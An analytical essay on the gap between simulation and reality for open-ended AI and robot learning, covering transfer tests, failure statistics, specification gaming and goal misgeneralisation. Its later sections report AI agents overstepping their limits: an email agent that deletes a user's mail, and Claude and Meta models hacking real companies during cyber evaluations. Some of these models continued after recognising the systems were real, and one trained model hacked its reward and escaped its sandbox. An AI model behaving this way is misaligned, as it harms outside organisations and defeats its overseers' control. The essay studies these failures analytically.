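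Most of these methods start from a real scene, which is their main limitation for open-ended search. A course that POET has just generated has no real counterpart to film, and no robot has walked it. The measure that Aljalbout and colleagues call offline replay error has the same limitation. It replays a real robot's recorded actions in the simulator and averages the squared distance between the simulated and real states. This requires no new trials, but it can't check behaviour that nobody has recorded.

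### The two-simulator test

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a cheaper check for open-ended systems. Researchers would train agents in one simulator and test them in a second, more accurate one that stands in for reality. For POET, they suggested either changing some physical constants of the obstacle-course simulator or rebuilding the courses in a more realistic physics engine. They didn't carry out the test, but one could run it as follows:

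1. Train walkers with POET in the first simulator, then stop all learning.
2. Train a comparison group in the same simulator for the same number of steps, but on a fixed set of hand-made courses.
3. Choose courses that neither group has seen, and build them in both simulators.
4. Run both groups on these courses in both simulators, counting falls separately from safe stops.
5. Train a few new walkers in the second simulator to confirm that the courses are passable there.

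The comparison group matters because the second simulator may simply be harder. These invented success rates show how to read the result:

| Walkers | First simulator | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with POET | 90% | 50% |
| Trained on fixed courses | 90% | 70% |
| Trained in the second simulator | — | 90% |

The new walkers complete 90% of the courses in the second simulator, so the courses are passable there. Changing simulators lowers the comparison group's completion rate by 20 points and the POET walkers' rate by 40, so POET's way of training accounts for the additional 20 points. If both groups had fallen to 50%, POET would have added nothing to the gap.

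A walker that fails in the second simulator depended on some detail of the first, though it might still work on a real robot if reality shares that detail. A walker that passes has coped with the differences between the two simulators, but both may get the same thing wrong. If neither can represent mud, for example, the test can't show how the walker would handle it. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that the test doesn't fully represent transfer to the real world.

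Whether a test changes the simulator's physical constants or its physics engine affects which errors it can find. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, describe an error that a change of constants could easily miss. In a popular benchmark, a policy placed a can in a basket and let go, and the can shot out at 22 metres a second. The physics engine, PhysX, had wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall and pushed the two apart in a single time step. On five container tasks, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included such an event.

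The researchers then placed the can in the basket in 300 positions, without a robot:

| Simulation | Positions from which the can flew out |
|---|---|
| PhysX, original settings | 91% |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% |
| PhysX, more precise contact calculation | 90% |
| MuJoCo, a different engine | 5% |

Changing the engine exposed the error, which changing the can's mass would not have done. Like sliding in Habitat, the error distorted rankings. Across five policies, the rank correlation with real-robot results was 0.40 in the original engine and 0.97 in a repaired one. Unlike sliding, which made agents look better than they were, this bug counted good placements as failures.

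Changing the second simulator's constants is easy, but it tests little if training has already randomised them. A walker trained with friction between 0.4 and 0.8 has in effect already practised for a test at 0.6. Using a different physics engine takes more work, and the two engines may still share simplifications. Engineers also have to keep the second simulator out of the search. If they repeatedly keep the walkers that do best in it, the search starts to select walkers that exploit its errors too, and the engineers need a third simulator for an independent test.

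### Swarms and SimEX

In 2020 Antoine Ligot and Mauro Birattari ran tests of this kind on robot swarms. They designed controllers with one simulated model of a robot and tested them with another, which they called pseudo-reality. Earlier work had shown that evolved neural networks outperform modular controllers in simulation but do worse on real robots, and the tests reproduced this reversal using only simulation. Ligot and Birattari already knew the real ranking, so they had not predicted it. In his 2023 doctoral thesis, Ligot studied pseudo-reality as a way to predict how well design methods will perform.

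Kegeleirs and colleagues made a similar comparison by swapping controllers between simulated e-pucks and Mercators. The modular method did better in the swap, as it did on the physical robots, but with only two methods, a random guess would have matched the physical result half the time.

Of the systems with an open-ended stage, SimEX came closest to a two-simulator test, because its developers tested it both in a second simulator and on a real robot. In both, the system almost never succeeded with practice alone, but five repair trials raised the success rate above 80%. The results from the second simulator had correctly indicated that the practised skills would rarely transfer to the robot without repair.

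The two tests used different tasks, which people had chosen. SimEX also produces code, whereas POET trains neural networks on terrain it generates. We therefore can't tell from SimEX or the swarm experiments whether a second simulator would predict how POET's walkers perform on a real robot.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Researchers write more about testing robots in simulation than about testing them in the real world. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers and counted 43 on testing in simulation and 13 on testing in the real world. But only physical trials can reveal dangers that every available simulator leaves out, and finding rare dangers takes many trials.

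Suppose a policy fails dangerously with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this chance drops to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot that does the task 1,000 times a day would fail about ten times a day. The next table gives the same limit for other numbers of trials, with the robot time they need at six minutes per trial, the pace of the LoCoBot experiments.

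| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 30 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12.5 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 125 days |

Real-world trials are often not independent. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026) reports trials in which Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot searched a university floor for 11 kinds of object, making three attempts at each from each of two starting points. Spot succeeded in 30 of 66 trials (45.5%), compared with a reported 53.9% in simulation. All three attempts had the same outcome in 16 of the 22 combinations of object and starting point, but if the attempts had been independent, this would be expected in only about six. Repeating a trial from the same starting point therefore added less information than the total of 66 suggests.

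In two of the trials, an operator had to stop Spot as it tried to walk through glass. Both trials began at the same starting point, so a team that tested only from the other would not have seen this failure.

An open-ended search makes the problem much bigger because it produces many policies. It might yield 1,000, each with its own neural network. Successful tests of one policy don't show that another is safe, since the second may move in a completely different way. Testing each policy 300 times would take 300,000 trials, or about three and a half years of non-stop work for one robot. Even then, if every policy had a true failure rate of 1%, about 49 of the 1,000 would complete all 300 trials without a failure.

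Engineers could instead run 300 trials in total, picking a policy at random each time. If they saw no failures, they could conclude that the collection's average failure rate is probably below 1%. But a collection in which nine policies always fail would pass this test about 7% of the time. The average is useful if the robot will also pick its policies at random, but not if it will use one of them all day.

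### When a pass expires

All these calculations assume that the policy stays the same after the test, but an open-ended system may keep learning. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who are mainly concerned with agents built on language models, describe the problem formally. They call anything the system produces an artifact, which for a robot could be a new policy. Their estimate at time t of the risk from an artifact A is

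R_t(A) = E[ h(A) | M_t ]

where h(A) is the harm the artifact does and M_t is what an observer has learned by time t. An artifact is acceptably safe if this risk is no greater than a threshold ε. A safety certificate fails over time if, for some t < t′ < t*,

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε

In words, the artifact from time t′ meets the threshold, but the one from the later time t* does not. Suppose the threshold is a 1% chance of a dangerous fall. In January a robot shuffles and falls dangerously in 0.1% of its attempts. By March it has learned to jump over gaps, and the rate is 3%. The January trials were sound, but they tested a policy that the robot no longer uses.

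The condition is too narrow for the reality gap because both of its estimates use what the observer knows at time t. If the March policy depends on a simulator error that nobody has noticed, its estimated risk could stay below the threshold while its true risk is above the threshold. The condition also describes something that won't necessarily happen. A system that keeps producing new behaviour becomes harder to predict, but the robot could just as well have learned a safer gait by March.

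The obvious remedy is to stop the learning at release and repeat the tests before every update. At six minutes a trial, 300 trials take one robot 30 hours, so if the system updated its policy every day, the robot couldn't finish testing one update before the next. Freezing the policy also doesn't protect against changes in the hardware. OpenAI's earlier block-turning policy, though unchanged, did much worse after the researchers modified the robot hand.

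## How serious the gap is as a safety problem

Testing can't rule out rare failures, so some of them will first appear when a robot is already in use. How much harm they do depends on more than the reality gap:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of a dangerous failure × average damage per failure

Closing the gap lowers the chance that a robot fails on any given attempt. The total harm also depends on how many robots people deploy, how heavy and fast they are, and who is standing nearby. For example, a swarm of small, light robots such as e-pucks can transfer very badly from simulation without hurting anyone.

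### What makes a transfer failure dangerous

The gap is a safety concern partly because engineers rarely foresee the failures it causes. They correct the simulator errors they know about, or train the policy to cope with them, so the errors that remain at release tend to be ones nobody noticed.

Still, engineers can sometimes protect people from a failure without predicting it. Limiting a robot arm's speed and force reduces the damage when the arm swings too far, whether the cause is a wrong friction value or a slow motor. Such limits help less when stopping is itself dangerous, such as when a robot is carrying someone down stairs.

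A policy can also run into simulated workers thousands of times without injuring anyone, but the same mistake can injure people once the policy controls a real robot. The risk to bystanders depends on how the developers stage their trials. Testing in a fenced laboratory will catch many failures before the robot operates near bystanders, but only those whose causes are present in the laboratory. A laboratory without glass walls, for example, can't reveal how a robot reacts to them.

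The number of robots outside laboratories is growing. Unitree, the Chinese company that makes the G1 humanoid, reported shipping more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. The G1 weighs about 35 kilograms, so a fall that lowers its centre of mass by 60 centimetres releases about 200 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram suitcase dropped from two metres. If it fell on an adult, it would probably cause only bruises, but it might injure a toddler more seriously.

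### Reported harm and lost performance

So far, researchers have mostly measured lost performance. The long flapping wings produced a quarter of their predicted lift, the silicone cubes crawled backwards, and OpenAI's robot hand dropped its cube. The most alarming moments were near misses, such as when an operator had to stop Spot from walking into glass. But researchers often choose small robots and controlled rooms because failures there do little damage, so these results are weak evidence about heavier machines in homes and warehouses.

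Accident reports cover more dangerous machines, but they are hard to use for judging how serious the gap is. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. The reports record details such as speed, weather and injuries, but not whether the software learned its behaviour in a simulator.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 illustrates the difficulty. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about six metres.

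She was seriously injured, and the crash looks like a robustness failure because the software misread an unusual situation. But Cruise blamed the collision-detection software in its recall notice, an explanation that doesn't involve a policy that had learned the wrong response in a simulator. One would need to know how Cruise developed and tested that software to count the crash as a failed transfer.

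Accident data is even scarcer for open-ended systems. Sheth and colleagues note that fully open-ended systems aren't yet widely deployed, so a low number of accidents wouldn't prove they are safe. The claim that many near-term risks come from transfer is a forecast that accident statistics can't yet confirm or refute.

### When better transfer raises the stakes

Poor transfer can protect the public. A robot that falls over every few minutes stays in the laboratory because nobody wants to buy it. If its developers narrow the gap, each use becomes safer, but the robot will be used much more often.

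Suppose a delivery robot fails dangerously in 3% of its attempts. Its developers discover this within a few dozen trials and keep it behind a fence. Some years later, they have reduced the rate 3,000-fold, to 1 in 100,000, and the company deploys 10,000 robots that each make 100 deliveries a day. Those million deliveries lead to ten dangerous failures a day on average, and these failures endanger people because the robots no longer operate behind a fence.

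The improved robot would also pass testing easily. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, it would have a 99.7% chance of completing 300 trials without a dangerous failure. A moderately inaccurate simulator may therefore be worse for public safety than a very inaccurate one, because the policies trained in it work well enough to sell.

Narrowing the gap can still be worthwhile. If the robots replace vans that cause 20 accidents a day, ten failures are an improvement. But a company that reports only the success rate has shown progress on transfer without showing progress on safety.

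### What a perfect simulator would leave unsolved

Even a policy trained in a flawless simulator could behave badly, for example through specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal objective in a way its designer didn't want. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

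The agent had trained in the same game its designers cared about, so there was no reality gap. It would still have circled in a more accurate simulation of water.

The other problem is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward had been correct, but during training the agent earned the same points whether it was aiming for the coin or for the end of the level.

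Here too the game's physics was identical in training and testing. An accurate simulator can place a coin anywhere, but a person or an algorithm has to choose where. An open-ended search might try different positions without a person specifying them, which is one way it could improve safety. Langosco and colleagues found that the agents ignored the coin less often when its position was random in some of the training levels.

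Ecoffet and colleagues anticipated this problem, which they call "agent incentives", meaning the goals a learning agent ends up with rather than the goals that drive the search. They compare it to human hunger, since evolution favoured a strong appetite when food was scarce, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation. They class this as a robustness problem because the old goal stops making sense when the environment changes.

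That makes their robustness category much wider than the reality gap. Human diets changed because people changed their surroundings, not because a simulator had misrepresented food. If every robustness failure counted as a failed transfer, the claim about near-term risk would be much easier to defend, but engineers would learn far less from it about where to look.

A comparison of three tests can help to separate the problems:

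| Where the bad behaviour first appears | Most likely problem |
|---|---|
| In training, where it earns a high reward | Specification gaming or simulator exploitation |
| In the same simulator, in new situations, with skills intact | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Only in the real environment | Reality gap |

The third row is the least certain, because the real environment may also contain situations that the simulator could have represented but training left out. A robot that never saw a vase in training might break one even if the simulator's physics is perfect.

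Open-ended search probably makes specification gaming harder to prevent, because its designer rewards something indirect, such as survival or novelty, instead of the desired result. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that this may make open-ended search harder to keep safe than directed search. None of this difficulty comes from inaccurate physics simulation.

### How later work ranks the risk

Two later papers on open-ended AI discuss its dangers at length, and neither treats transfer from simulation as a central one.

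Hughes and colleagues, who argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, organise the risks by how knowledge passes between people and machines. An AI might create something dangerous or act on a wrong goal, a category in which they include specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. People might fail to understand what the system produces or be unable to steer it. Society might adapt too slowly, and parts that are safe on their own might interact badly.

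Elsewhere in their paper, they treat transfer as an opportunity. They suggest that agents could train on an endless supply of tasks in learned world models and then cross what they call a "rapidly closing" gap into the real world. In the section on risk, they warn that the dangers become more pressing once systems move from narrow simulations to broader ones or to the real world. So they share the concern about deployment, but they worry about what a capable agent will do there rather than about wrong lessons it learned from the simulator.

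Sheth and colleagues list seven risks of open-ended systems. The systems are unpredictable, hard to control and hard to align with human values. Their results are difficult to reproduce or trace to a cause. The systems can also waste resources and disrupt society. The last risk is a trade-off, since Sheth and colleagues think no system can maximise safety, speed and novelty together. Their table comparing open-ended systems with AI in general lists robustness failures and specification gaming under AI in general, and emergent misalignment, drifting values and cascading failures under open-ended systems.

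They mention simulation mainly as a safety measure. High-fidelity simulations and sandboxes (sealed test environments) would let a system explore while people limit its effects on the world. This protects people only if the simulation represents the danger and the sandbox stays sealed.

The emphasis has changed since 2020 partly because the systems under discussion have changed, from POET's walkers and OpenAI's robot hand to agents built on language models. Unlike software, a robot's policy has to cope with friction, so a list of software risks that omits transfer is not evidence that transfer is unimportant for robots. Neither paper measures how often the different kinds of failure occur. Their rankings are based on arguments about where the technology is going.

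Software agents nevertheless have their own version of the gap. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent running on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate a person's accounts. The agent had been told to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the program compressed the contents and lost that instruction. The agent then began deleting the user's emails, and she couldn't stop it remotely.

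The user, Meta researcher Summer Yue, wrote afterwards that the same set-up had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so much larger that it triggered the compression. The test inbox had represented the emails accurately but not how many there were.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Language-model agents practise and take tests in simulated computer environments, which may contain copies of websites, fictional companies or deliberately vulnerable networks. In a capture-the-flag test, which measures hacking ability, the agent has to retrieve secret information from another machine. In 2026 several such tests affected uninvolved organisations.

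On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

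Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, meant the target companies to be fictional and the network to be closed. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were in fact connected to the internet. Anthropic's statement says explicitly that the models took the real systems for part of the exercise, at least at first. They reacted differently when signs of reality appeared:

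| Model | Intended target | What it reached | Reaction to signs that this was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A fictional company | A real company with the same name as the fictional one | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A fictional company's systems | 15 real systems, including one at a security company | Suspected early on that the internet was real, then persuaded itself otherwise |
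| Internal research model | A fictional target it couldn't reach | An unrelated company's application | Treated it as simulated for most of the run, then concluded it was real and stopped |

Unlike most of the robot failures, these incidents caused documented harm to outsiders. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

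Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that were involved in the incidents, or about one in 23,500. A random check of 300 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six.

Mythos 5's reasoning shows how a real environment can look fake. The model noted that its actions would be unacceptable on the real internet. But it didn't recognise that the digital certificates securing its connections were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged. A language model's training data ends before its release, so an accurate date can look like a mistake. Mythos 5 had also been told that everything was simulated, and it interpreted later evidence to fit.

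Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August. Reuters (2026) reported that one of Meta's models had hacked a real company after an error by Irregular gave the model internet access. The test network was again supposed to be closed. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta compares the incident to those at other developers, but its quoted remarks don't address whether the model thought the company was part of the exercise. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the company's internal systems.

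None of these models was strictly an open-ended learner, because people had set each challenge and the models weren't inventing tasks or accumulating skills. But they could choose how to reach the goal, and several looked beyond the intended target when they couldn't reach it. An open-ended search would do this more often, because its purpose is to try things its designers hadn't planned.

### Containment failures or reality-gap failures

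All the incidents at Anthropic and Meta were containment failures. If the test network had been closed, the models could not have reached a real company, even if they had misjudged the network. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) takes this view of the Muse Spark case in a letter to Meta, asking about the company's sandboxing, monitoring and decision to test with reduced safeguards.

Anthropic's three incidents also involved a mismatch between simulation and reality, but they differed from the usual case in robotics, where engineers deliberately move a policy into the real world and it fails because the simulator was wrong. In these incidents, nobody intended a transfer, and the models' skills worked well on the real systems. But the assumption that actions had no consequences outside the exercise no longer held. The incidents are therefore more like the warehouse robot that drives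 at real workers than the silicone cubes that crawled backwards.

This explanation fits the internal research model best, since that model stopped when it recognised its mistake, and fits Opus 4.7 worst. Opus 4.7 reasoned in two of its four runs that the real company must be part of the exercise, but it never stopped on the grounds that the system was real. A false belief about the environment can explain how these attacks began, but not why they continued.

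Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed poor operational security, but also blamed two alignment problems in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task.

The same statement mentions an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so leaky containment can't fully explain such behaviour.

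These are the companies' own accounts, and Anthropic was still planning an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Statements about what a model believed rest largely on its written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced its actions. In August, Anthropic said it was an open question how far the models had worked out that they had real internet access.

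As one remedy for the mismatch, Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody configures the network wrongly, the description becomes false and may mislead the model, but the instruction still applies. Similarly, a speed limit on a robot protects people even if the simulator's friction was wrong.

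Anthropic also asks testers to check that each challenge can be solved, because agents that can't reach their target tend to look for another way. It has added monitoring that can block an action before it takes effect. Neither measure requires the test environment to match the real one perfectly.

### Habits learned in faulty training environments

Training environments for software agents, like physics engines, can contain errors that reward the wrong behaviour. For example, the automatic checker for a programming task might accept an answer that doesn't solve the task. An agent that learns to fool checkers in training may do so elsewhere, including in real use.

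In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model had carried habits from some tasks into others where they didn't apply. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, and the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't have one. The hide-and-seek agents' habit of locking every box could also outlast the reason they learned it.

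In a larger check in the spring, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as exploitable rewards, broken tasks and wrong settings. It put these back into use only after repairs. Some flawed environments still got through, in part because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible, then tested it in simulated scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies, and it would tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

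The experiment is good evidence that errors in training environments can teach a general willingness to cheat, since the comparison included the same model without the extra training. It is weaker evidence about what caused the real incidents. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to them but hasn't established that they did, and says that such environments wouldn't be the only cause.

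The test also has its own reality gap. Another language model simulated every computer system, so the researchers observed what the agent does to simulated companies. An agent that recognised the simulation might behave worse than it would with real victims, or better if it suspected that someone was watching. Testing it on real companies would settle the matter but could not be justified.

This kind of flaw fits the four-step argument about transfer fairly well. Developers train the agent in simulated environments because real ones are too slow and risky, some of those environments contain errors, and what the agent learns from the errors can persist after deployment. The main difference is that the error is often in the reward, so under the usual categories it starts as a specification problem. It becomes a robustness problem only when the agent repeats the learned behavior in environments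 that never rewarded it.

### Simulated customers

Agents that deal with people face another gap, because developers often use a language model to play the user. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents released in 2024, one model plays a shop's assistant and another plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an item. This costs far less than hiring people and allows thousands of conversations.

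*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares such simulated customers with real participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the shop tasks. The agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. On hard tasks, the agents succeeded less often with simulated customers than with real people, and on moderately difficult tasks they succeeded more often.

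A shift of nine points caused only by the choice of simulator is large enough to reverse the ranking of two similar agents. The study was about testing, but training could make the problem worse. An agent that trains with simulated customers receives a reward for whatever works on them. If they always give the right order number, the agent never learns to check it. If a real customer then misreads a digit, the agent might cancel a stranger's order, and the conversation would look as competent as those in the simulation.
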